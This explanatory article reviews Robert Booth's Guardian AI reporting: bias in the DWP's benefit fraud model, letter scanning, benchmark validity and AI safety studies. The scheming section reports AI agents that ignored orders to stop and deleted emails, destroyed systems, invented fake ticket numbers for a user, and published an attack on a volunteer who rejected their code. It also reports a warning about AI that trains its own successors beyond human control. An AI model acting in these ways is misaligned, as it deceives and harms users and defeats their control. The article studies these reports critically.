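# Robert Booth's Guardian reporting on AI risk and UK technology policy

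## Robert Booth's career and the sources of his AI stories

Robert Booth is the UK technology editor of the Guardian, a British daily newspaper. He writes about artificial intelligence, the regulation of social media and the use of technology in public services. He was previously the paper's social affairs correspondent. His AI stories range from bias in a government system for detecting benefit fraud to warnings of catastrophe from people who run AI companies. Some rest on a government department's internal analysis and others on one executive's forecast, so readers need to know a story's source to judge how far to trust it.

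The account of Booth's stories below relies on the documents behind them and on other outlets' reports of them, not on the Guardian's own text. Some headlines and dates come from directories of journalists' work. These directories help identify the topics Booth has covered, but their summaries can't establish what his articles say.

### From social affairs to technology

Booth has covered housing and homelessness for more than two decades, according to his biography in The Orwell Foundation's *Judges*. In 2025 he judged the foundation's prize for reporting on homelessness. Bridgehead Communications' profile, *Robert Booth*, also lists care workers, poverty, the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 and its aftermath among his subjects. The judges of the National Press Awards for 2018 highly commended him in the Specialist Journalist of the Year category,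 according to the Society of Editors' *National Press Awards Winners*.

It is unclear when Booth moved to technology. Live Forever Club's directory entry, *Robert Booth*, updated on 30 August 2024, still lists his old title, while The Orwell Foundation's biography of him as a 2025 panel judge lists the new one. This suggests he moved between the end of August 2024 and 2025, but directory entries are often out of date, so he may have moved earlier.

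Booth was interested in algorithms before he held that title. As social affairs correspondent, he asked welfare advisers to put him in touch with people whom automated systems had rated "high risk" when they claimed housing benefit or council tax benefit from their local council. Bridgehead Communications cites a similar appeal from 2019 to claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people of working age. When he later wrote about AI in the benefits system, he had been working on the subject from the claimants' side for at least five years.

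Booth currently covers a broad range of subjects. One directory profile, *Robert Booth*, lists 23 of his pieces from May to August 2026. Five are about Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments. Several others are about children's use of social media, and the rest include pieces on datacentres in Scotland, American export controls on AI models and a billing error at Amazon's cloud business. Bridgehead Communications, which tracks only health and social care coverage, found 12 pieces between September 2025 and July 2026, including one on teenagers who turn to chatbots for mental health support and one on a Harvard trial of AI diagnosis in emergency care. Bridgehead warns on its profile that software reads the bylines automatically and that the list is incomplete.

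Booth is not the only Guardian journalist who covers AI, so a story on the subject can be attributed to him only if it carries his byline. *Dan Milmo*, a 2025 speaker profile from London Tech Week, describes Milmo as the paper's technology business editor, who had covered the rise of generative AI as its global technology editor.

### The benefits department and the AI testing institute

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the benefits system, including Universal Credit. People who have just claimed Universal Credit and can't wait for their first regular payment can ask for an early one, called an advance. The DWP uses a machine-learning model to flag which of these requests might be fraudulent.

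The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that studies the most advanced AI systems, which the government calls "frontier" AI. Rishi Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team then about four months old. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave it the task of testing new models before and after their release for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

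Geoffrey Irving, writing as the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, recalled in *Why I joined AISI* that when he arrived in April 2024, most of the technical work consisted of evaluations, which are experiments to find out whether a model has worrying capabilities and whether its safeguards hold. Irving himself worked mostly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe enough. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66m a year in funding. Its research covers cyber-attacks, the control of AI systems that may not behave as intended, and how AI could influence people's opinions. Companies that build leading models give its staff access to some of them before public release.

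The institute's name changed on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) gave the same security reasons to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee.

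How much changed is debatable. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That may well be true of its researchers' work, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, in which bias was one of the first risks the government named.

AISI can't help readers of Booth's stories with questions such as whether the DWP's fraud model treats groups of claimants differently, because the institute studies frontier systems and the government has said that bias is not its focus. Anyone who wants an answer depends on the DWP and on outsiders who can obtain its documents.

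### Four routes to a story

Those outsiders can use freedom of information (FOI) law, which lets anyone request recorded information from a public body and requires the body to release it unless an exemption applies. The great strength of this method is that it gives reporters documents officials wrote for their own use, which a department can't easily dismiss as a campaigner's claims. What the documents show depends on what the requester asked for and what the department chose to black out or withhold. The reporter doesn't have to be the one who makes the request. The DWP released its 11-page "fairness analysis" of the fraud model, a statistical comparison of how the system treats different groups, to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, as Computer Weekly reported in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

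If the requester or the newspaper publishes the document, a reader can compare it with the story line by line, except where information has been withheld. The DWP has published a description of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but the architecture section contains only a note that the department has withheld the information under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. The department is presumably worried that fraudsters who knew the design could get round it, but without that information outsiders cannot inspect how the model works.

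Campaigners say the secrecy goes well beyond the design. In Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop universal credit payments*, the charity's legal director, Ariane Adam, complained that the DWP had refused to give details despite many FOI requests. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* accuses the department of going to court to keep information about the model's data risks secret. Both groups oppose the DWP on this issue and have reason to put the case strongly, but the withheld entry in the department's own description fits what they say. Persistence also seems to matter, because in some cases the DWP released documents only after the requester had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the FOI regulator. People who asked for the same documents but didn't complain didn't get them. Gaps in what the DWP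 has released are therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Academic and campaign research reaches a newsroom much more easily, because the researchers usually want coverage. They or their press office send the reporter a paper or a summary, often under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. One example is a study of scheming, in which an AI system acts covertly or deceptively against its user's intentions. The researchers decide what to release and when, and they write the first description of what the findings mean.

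If the researchers publish the full study, readers can check how many cases they looked at, how they found them, and what they counted as an instance. These details are worth checking because a headline about AI behaviour can depend on a definition that appears only in the methods section. But readers can't see the research that nobody sent to a newspaper. A test in which a chatbot behaved well makes a poor press release, so even accurate stories about bad behaviour could give a misleading impression of how common it is.

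Interviews and lectures are another source, and they show what a person is willing to say in public. One example is Booth's interview with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In such an interview, the executive decides what to disclose, and the reporter chooses the questions and which answers to print. Someone in Kaplan's position is worth listening to because they know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, but they also have money and reputation at stake in how the public thinks about AI. It isn't obvious how that interest affects what they say, because a warning about the technology may both attract regulation and advertise how powerful the company's products are.

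A recording or transcript lets a reader check an executive's words and their context. Lectures are easier to check than private interviews because other people were present. Confirming that an executive made a prediction doesn't show that the prediction is correct. To judge that, a reader needs published evidence or has to wait for the outcome, which only works if the prediction included a date.

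Stories about disputes over government policy involve the most parties. Ministers, regulators, companies, unions and members of parliament all give reporters material that supports their side, such as statements, letters, committee reports and sometimes a leaked memo. When the mayor of London blocked a police contract with Palantir in May 2026, for instance, the mayor's office, the police and the company all had a case to make. No single party controls what comes out, so if one leaves something out, another is likely to point it out. Much of the material is also on the public record, so readers can look up a parliamentary debate or a committee's report themselves. With anonymous briefings, however, readers have only the reporter's judgement that the source was in a position to know.

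These routes overlap. In a February 2026 headline listed by Bridgehead Communications, newly revealed concerns among officials call a Palantir contract with the National Health Service into question, so the story involves both a disclosure and a policy dispute. Other pieces come from outside these routes. The directory *Robert Booth* includes an engineer's employment claim against Google and an interview with an activist jailed after a protest at OpenAI's offices. Stories like these are best checked against the court or tribunal record.

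### What Booth reports and what he believes

Booth is a news reporter, and most of the striking claims in his AI stories are other people's. In May 2026 he covered a lecture at Oxford University by Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders. The headline in the directory attributes to Clark, with the words "says Anthropic co-founder", the forecast that AI will help to make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year. The article is evidence that Clark made the forecast, but not of whether Booth finds it plausible. The same applies when Booth reports a campaigner's charge against a government department, or the department's denial.

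The choice of subjects shows what a reporter and their editors think is news, but it is a poor guide to the reporter's opinions. Three of the five Palantir stories in four months follow from the same decision by the mayor of London, so the five are not necessarily a sign of a campaign. Headlines are even weaker evidence of a reporter's opinions, because editors write them at most newspapers.

The closest thing to signed analysis in the directories is a piece from that same dispute. Its headline says that the row "goes to heart of how public services should use AI", which is a judgement about the dispute's importance. The summary beneath it sets out the arguments of the police, ministers, critics and technology experts. It gives no conclusion of Booth's own, though a summary could easily have omitted one. The piece suggests that Booth thought the dispute raised a larger question about public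 services, but there is too little evidence to say which answer he favours.

No talk or interview in which Booth gives his own view of AI risk has come to light, though one may exist. In his appeal to welfare advisers he called the councils' algorithms secretive, but he was complaining about disclosure, and the algorithms were simple scoring systems rather than the frontier models that AISI tests. Where he has plainly given an opinion under his own name, it was on his previous beat. As a judge for The Orwell Foundation in 2025, he praised a team from the news site MyLondon for work that "took the reader to the heart of London’s homelessness crisis".

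## Documents on AI in the benefits system

On 6 December 2024 Booth reported that the DWP had found bias in the model that flags Universal Credit advances for fraud checks. His report drew on a fairness analysis obtained by the Public Law Project, which the DWP had redacted so heavily that outsiders could not tell which groups the model treated worse. Seven months later the department published fuller figures, which support some criticisms of the model and weaken others.

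### From request to decision

Advances are loans to claimants. In the year to March 2025 the DWP paid out 1.4 million of them, worth £0.8bn. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, traces the model back to a 2020 report by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog. The NAO estimated that fraudsters had made about 100,000 false claims for advances, worth between £98m and £147m, in 18 months. The department responded with several new controls, including the model. Earlier, the department had made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay.

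When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends data about the claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. The DWP trained the model on past requests and their outcomes, so a new request scores highly if it resembles old ones that staff judged fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines the advance. A refusal doesn't automatically end the underlying claim, and the claimant can appeal or ask again.

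The department doesn't show the employee the score or say that the request came from the model. It also mixes in control cases so that staff don't assume every case is suspicious.

### The February 2024 analysis

The analysis behind Booth's story dates from February 2024. Computer Weekly reported that the DWP found "statistically significant" differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what happened to them afterwards. A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large or unfair. The department had expected some of the differences because it already associated disabled people and those aged 25 and over with higher rates of Universal Credit payments.

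The DWP did not analyse race, sex, sexual orientation or religion, but it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" on these grounds because its safeguards apply to everyone. The redactions hid which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly, how it treated different nationalities, and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others.

The Public Law Project had sought these results for some time. It gave evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, and says the DWP then promised to publish its fairness analyses with its 2023–24 accounts. The department published a conclusion but not the results. The Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* quotes the department's argument that the details would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". When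 the redacted analysis later came out, Caroline Selman, a senior research fellow at the charity, told the Guardian that the DWP must end its "hurt first, fix later" approach.

A DWP spokesperson told the Guardian that the tool "does not replace human judgement" and that a caseworker always looks at all the available information. Computer Weekly objected that the analysis left out automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a computer tells them. If caseworkers assume that a flagged request is probably fraudulent, their review is a weaker safeguard than the spokesperson's reply suggests. The magazine asked the DWP whether it had looked into this and had received no answer by publication.

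Hiding the score from staff is a sensible precaution against automation bias, but it works less well if employees know that nearly every referral comes from the model, because they can then assume that any given case does. The DWP withholds the figures on how often it uses the model, so outsiders can't check what share of referrals come from it.

The department's reply also doesn't address the model's selection of claimants. A caseworker can save a genuine claimant from a wrong refusal but has no say over whom the model selects, and the analysis had found that it selected people unevenly. Being selected seems to do most people little harm. In 2024–25 the median wait for claimants whom the model flagged and staff then approved was one day, while those who faced no fraud check typically got their money the same day. The median doesn't show how long the longest waits were, though, and people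 ask for advances because they are short of money.

### Relative likelihood

In July 2025 the DWP published an assessment of the model for the year to 31 March 2025, this time with numbers. Its measure is *relative likelihood*: the rate at which something happens to one group, divided by the rate for a comparison group. The department uses the group with the most requests for comparison. A value of 1 means that the two rates are equal, and the DWP calls anything outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". (1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80, so it doesn't matter which group goes on top.)

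The DWP compares groups on two measures. The relative likelihood of referral compares the share of each group's requests that the model marks as high risk. The relative likelihood of correct referral compares the share of those high-risk requests that staff then decline.

Here is an example with invented figures. In group A, 10,000 people ask for an advance and the model flags 200 of them, or 2%. In group B, 1,000 people ask and the model flags 50, or 5%. Group B's relative likelihood of referral is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. Staff then decline 60 of the 200 flagged requests from group A (30%) and 10 of the 50 from group B (20%), so group B's relative likelihood of correct referral is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. Both values are notable. The model flags group B more often, and a smaller share of those flags are correct. People whom the model flags and staff then approve make up 1.4% of group A and 4% of group B.

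These are the real values from the statistical annex:

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
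| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem is with older claimants. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. The DWP admitted that for these age groups the model is "not working as effectively as we would expect". The figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over matters less than it seems to, because most people that age can't claim Universal Credit and the few who can made up 0.1% of the data.

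The illness figures are surprising after the row over the 2024 analysis. The Public Law Project had argued that the system discriminated against people with disabilities, yet in 2024–25 the model referred people who reported an illness at about a third of the rate of those who didn't. This doesn't prove the charity wrong, because the data come from a different year and an illness isn't always a disability. But it does show that readers could safely conclude little from a redacted finding of "disparity".

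The DWP counts a result as good when the two values move in the same direction, because it reasons that a group with more fraudulent requests should get more referrals. This test is lenient, since couples pass it with both values below 1 even though the model referred them almost as often as single people and was correct about a quarter as often. A referral also counts as "correct" only if an employee declined the request, so if staff are too suspicious of a group, the model will look more accurate for that group than it is.

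Of the protected characteristics (traits on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination), the DWP measured only age. Its equality questions are optional for claimants, and it uses the answers only if at least 70% of a group has given them. Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had done so. Trendall reports that Amnesty International, the human rights charity, told the Public Accounts Committee that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

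The department treated nationality, couple status and reported illness as extra, unprotected characteristics. In 2024 it had listed nationality, marital status and disability as protected. The change makes sense for couple status, since couples may not be married, and for reported illness. It is harder to accept for nationality, because section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race.

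The DWP found the model 2.9 times as good at identifying fraudulent requests as a random sample. The annex describes that sample as low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". Presumably this means the department took the same percentage of each group or reweighted the results. If half the sample had been high-risk requests, its fraud rate would have been at least half that of the high-risk group, and the ratio could not have exceeded 2.

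A model that is three times as good as chance at finding fraud can still be wrong in most of its referrals. If, hypothetically, 5% of all requests were fraudulent, 15% of its referrals would be correct and the other 85% would involve genuine claimants. The DWP has published ratios between groups but not the underlying percentages, so the real figure is unknown.

### The result for non-UK nationals

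The DWP describes its finding on nationality in two conflicting ways. In paragraph 21 of the assessment, it says staff were as likely to reject a referred request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. In paragraph 25, it says that for non-UK nationals, as for some age groups, more frequent referral went with a "reduced likelihood of those referrals being correct". The annex supports paragraph 21, with a value of 0.97, which is not significantly different from 1.

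Paragraph 21 is more favourable to the model but doesn't establish that it is fair. If the model is equally accurate for both groups and refers one of them 2.27 times as often, it also sends at least 2.27 times as large a share of that group through a fraud check that ends in approval. Whether this is unfair depends on what one thinks fairness requires. The result can satisfy someone who wants each flag to be equally reliable, but not someone who wants genuine claimants to face the same risk of a needless check. The DWP wasn't satisfied and promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality and then repeat the analysis, but it gave no date.

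The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which checks that UK public bodies respect the rights EU citizens and some other Europeans kept after Brexit, closed its case on the matter in August 2026 without further action. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), IMA staff were satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model" after officials showed them classified information, including on a site visit. The IMA concluded that the people it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage.

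There is some reason to trust the assurance, because the IMA saw material that campaigners haven't. But a model can produce a disparity by nationality without using nationality, if it uses a characteristic that is more common among foreign claimants. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model flags 10% of requests from people with a new bank account and 1% of the rest. If 30% of non-UK nationals and 10% of UK nationals have a new account, the model will flag 3.7% of non-UK nationals and 1.9% of UK nationals, a relative likelihood of 1.95.

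The DWP offers a similar explanation. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, it argues, so their requests may look like genuine ones from a particular group. Past decisions may also be a cause. If staff used to check foreign claimants more closely, they would have caught more of the fraud in that group and missed more of it among other claimants, and a model trained on the results would flag foreign claimants more often. Outsiders can't tell which of these causes applies, because the DWP withholds the development data. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields in its public record of the model.

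The IMA's finding therefore rebuts the claim that the model penalises people for being foreign, but it does not explain the 2.27 figure. The IMA also looked only at Europeans, whereas the DWP's figure covers all non-UK nationals, so both could be right if the disparity mainly affects people from outside Europe.

### Savings and later developments

The DWP defends the model as a "reasonable and proportionate" response to fraud, so it matters how much fraud the model stops. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025) contains the first figures. Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's permanent secretary (its most senior official), told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5m in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is roughly 2,300 a year, in a system that pays out 1.4 million advances. The DWP didn't tell Trendall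 whether the savings exceed what it has spent on the model. Selman said the savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud indirectly. That is plausible, since fraudsters may give up when they expect checks, but the effect is hard to attribute to the model in particular. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances totalled between zero and £60m in 2024–25. Schofield said the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure the rate and infers the figure from its wider fraud statistics.

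Trendall expected the DWP to describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" during 2026. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The letter is a starting point for finding out whether retraining has narrowed the gaps.

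*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) draws on 51 FOI requests, of which the DWP had fully answered seven, and identifies four more models that the department was piloting. The models were designed to detect undeclared partners, undeclared savings, and fraud or error in housing costs and self-employed earnings. In November 2026 the department was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff again making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

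A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results for each protected group. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The reply included no figures for any group. The statement may be literally true if a caseworker's review of an advance doesn't count as investigating a claim, but an MP who relied on it would not learn that the advances model exists.

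### Dropped prototypes and scanned letters

In January 2025, Booth published two more stories about the DWP, also based on FOI disclosures. The first reported that the department had dropped at least six AI prototypes. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) credits the Guardian with the news and says the prototypes were meant to improve areas including staff training, jobcentre services, disability payments and communications. Tech Monitor attributed the decisions to problems with scaling, reliability and testing.

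Two of the six had names, A-cubed and Aigent. A-cubed gave quick summaries of rules and policy to work coaches, the jobcentre staff who help people find work. Aigent summarised evidence for decision letters about personal independence payment, a disability benefit. The DWP had presented both as examples of how AI could help its staff.

A government spokesperson replied that such projects are "deliberately short", that not all are meant to last, and that the government can use the lessons later. This is a fair point, and some evidence supports it. Dent's *DWP AI* (2025), drawing on her own FOI requests, reports that the DWP had tried A-cubed at only a few sites, had told staff not to enter personal information, and was using the lessons in a new tool called DWP Ask. The NAO's *DWP's approach to innovation* also judged the department's experiments valuable, though it thought the DWP could share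 what it learns more effectively. A department that never dropped a prototype would probably be testing too little. It is more awkward that the DWP had advertised two of these projects as successes, and that the public learned they had ended only through FOI requests.

The second story was about Whitemail, a system that the DWP kept. It scans letters from claimants to find people who may need urgent help, such as those who mention suicide or domestic abuse. The DWP doesn't tell claimants that it scans their letters this way. In an internal data protection assessment, officials wrote that these people "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity that helps people in financial difficulty, called it "deeply troubling" to process medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent.

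Ten months later, the DWP described the system in *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. The system handles about 25,000 documents a day. Software turns each letter into text, including any handwriting, and removes personal details. BART, a language model developed by Facebook's AI researchers, then compares the text with a set of themes. It turns each theme into a statement, such as that the writer is in financial hardship, and estimates whether the letter implies it. Letters that match go on a daily list for staff, who decide whether to step in. A second tool sorts the rest by subject, such as a change of address.

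Whitemail is a much gentler use of AI than the advances model. It doesn't affect anyone's benefits, and the DWP has kept its older procedures, so anyone the scanner misses should be no worse off than before. The complaint about secrecy is still a good one. Fraud prevention can't justify that secrecy, because nobody is under suspicion. Removing names doesn't make the letters permanently anonymous either, because each carries a reference number that staff need to identify and help the claimant.

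It is also unclear how well the scanner works. Before launch, the developers tested it on at least 15 made-up documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. Staff then checked its output daily in a controlled trial and adjusted the scanner. The DWP reports "stable performance" but hasn't published the share of vulnerable people it finds. When an MP asked about its effectiveness in February 2025, the minister Andrew Western gave no numbers but said staff had adopted it widely because of its "positive impact on customer experience" (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025).

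## Studies of AI safety and warnings from Anthropic's founders

The DWP withholds many of the figures behind its claims, but two studies that Booth covered, in November 2025 and March 2026, describe their methods in detail and include figures that weaken some of their own conclusions. Booth has also reported warnings from two of Anthropic's founders, which are harder to check because they concern the future.

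### Weaknesses in AI benchmarks

In November 2025 Booth reported on a review, led by the Oxford Internet Institute, of 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. AISI contributed to the review. The Guardian's headline highlighted safety tests.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines whether benchmarks have *construct validity*, meaning they measure what they claim to measure. People may claim that a model has a doctor's expertise because it does well on a medical exam, but exams test only a small part of what doctors do.

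The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers about benchmarks and language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable new benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined those and kept 445. The team also checked the automated screening against human judgement on 50 papers and found that the model had kept eight of the nine it should have.

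Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, a reader can't tell a real difference from luck. If one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84, the choice of questions could easily explain the gap.

The questions were often a poor sample of the skill being tested. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever data was easy to obtain, and 38% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. The team gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because students sit it without calculators. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. Reuse also makes a model more likely to have seen the questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only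 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

The finding about definitions is weaker than the publicity suggested. The Oxford Internet Institute said in its press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), that around half of the benchmarks tested abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". In fact, the reviewers found that 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition. They judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, but a researcher can define "harmlessness" clearly and still use a definition that others reject.

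The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Two of them independently assessed each of 46 papers. They gave the same answer 54% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether a paper defined what it measured, barely better than tossing coins, and 49% of the time on whether a definition was contested. Agreement was also poor on how realistic the tasks were and how the questions were chosen, so the percentages on all these points are rough.

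Safety tests made up a small share of the sample. Benchmarks of alignment, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, accounted for 8.1%, or about 36 of the 445, compared with 18.5% for reasoning. Some tests relevant to safety may be in other categories, but the review mainly covers academic benchmarks of what models can do. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the tests that AI companies run on their own models. The headline's emphasis has some support, because Bean and colleagues point out that alignment benchmarks often measure contested concepts.

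The team made eight recommendations. Developers should define what they are measuring, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions and disclose the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse models' errors and explain why the benchmark is valid.

The team illustrated its advice by applying it to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. It concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. It was more cautious about treating a good score as evidence of logical reasoning in general. The whole review can sensibly be read in the same way, as showing that flawed benchmarks can still be useful but often support narrower claims than people make with them.

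*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a later study of the subject by other researchers, examines 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. A benchmark has both if its scores correlate with scores on tests of similar qualities but not with scores on tests of different ones.

### Reports of scheming on X

In March 2026 Booth reported on an AISI-funded study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The centre found 698 incidents of apparent scheming by AI systems in real-world use.

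Earlier evidence of scheming came mostly from experiments, which critics had called artificial. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead searched X, formerly Twitter, for conversations with AI systems that users had shared. They collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, removed the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of each remaining post's evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers counted posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event.

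| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected from X | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

News outlets reported the sample as either 18,000 or 180,000 transcripts. The correct figure is 180,000, though this is the number of posts that passed a deliberately loose filter. Fewer than 0.5% of them scored 5 or more.

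The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that includes open disobedience as well as scheming. In one case, an AI agent (a system that can carry out tasks by itself) openly ignored a user's repeated orders to stop and deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Other cases are closer to deception. For several months, Grok, the chatbot on X, told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

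Most of the evidence was moderate at best. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

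To keep the scoring strict, the researchers told Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt and tested it on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate matters across 183,420 posts. The real rate is unknown, but if Claude wrongly gave a passing score to one post in 500, about 367 of the 895 passing posts would be false alarms.

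Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that misunderstood instructions could explain some of the most damaging incidents better than scheming toward a hidden goal. One coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work, and another, at Amazon's cloud business, caused a 13-hour outage.

### Why the number of incidents rose

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month of the study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The study ran for five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, though some coverage said six.

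More attention to AI could produce a rise like this even if the systems behaved no worse, so the researchers compared the rise with two measures of how much people were posting. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. General attention therefore can't explain most of the increase. A change in what people post could explain more of it, for example if users learned to include better screenshots, which would raise their posts' scores.

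Neither measure adjusts for growth in the use of AI agents. Suppose one session in 100,000 with an agent leads to an incident that someone posts about. If the number of sessions grew from 6.5 million to 31.9 million a month, posted incidents would rise from 65 to 319 a month with no change in how the agents behave. Use probably did grow fast, because companies released several new agents and models during the study. One was OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that came out in November 2025 and appears in at least two of the examples.

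The researchers list more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to scheme as possible explanations, but they don't claim to know the cause. They call for more work to separate these explanations, which would require the total number of sessions, a figure they didn't have. They also think substantial under-reporting is likely, so the true number is almost certainly higher than 698, though they can't say by how much.

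Some coverage was less careful. Common Dreams, an American news site, said chatbots were "increasingly going rogue", which the study can't show. It also quoted an expert who blamed "hyperbolic marketing" for encouraging people to use AI for riskier tasks. If so, wider and riskier use would explain at least part of the rise. Satyen K. Bordoloi, a columnist for the technology site Sify, complained that the report's language was "doing the heavy lifting instead of its data". His criticism is fair about the word "scheming" but not about the analysis, which includes most of the caveats a critic would want. The study is good evidence that these behaviours occur outside the laboratory, but not of how common they are.

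### Jared Kaplan on AI that trains its successors

Booth's interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, appeared in December 2025 and concerned *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Landymore reports in *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom* that Kaplan predicted that, between 2027 and 2030, humanity would have to decide whether to let this happen. Kaplan called it "the ultimate risk".

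Companies already use large models to help train smaller ones, but this mostly lets the smaller model catch up with the larger one. Kaplan was worried about a process that produces models better than the best existing one without human involvement. He asked whether people would lose control of it, and whether they would even know what the AI systems were doing.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, imagines a method of keeping AI systems aligned that is 99.9% accurate each time a system builds its successor. If errors carry over from one generation to the next, accuracy falls to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, after 50 generations and to about 61% after 500. Real errors may not accumulate this way, because later systems could correct some of them. But the example shows why a method that works well enough today might not be good enough for a long chain of successors.

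Kaplan was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests. He said AI would be able to do "most white-collar work" in two to three years, so by the end of 2028 at the latest. He conceded that progress might stop and today's AI might be the best there will ever be, but he didn't expect that.

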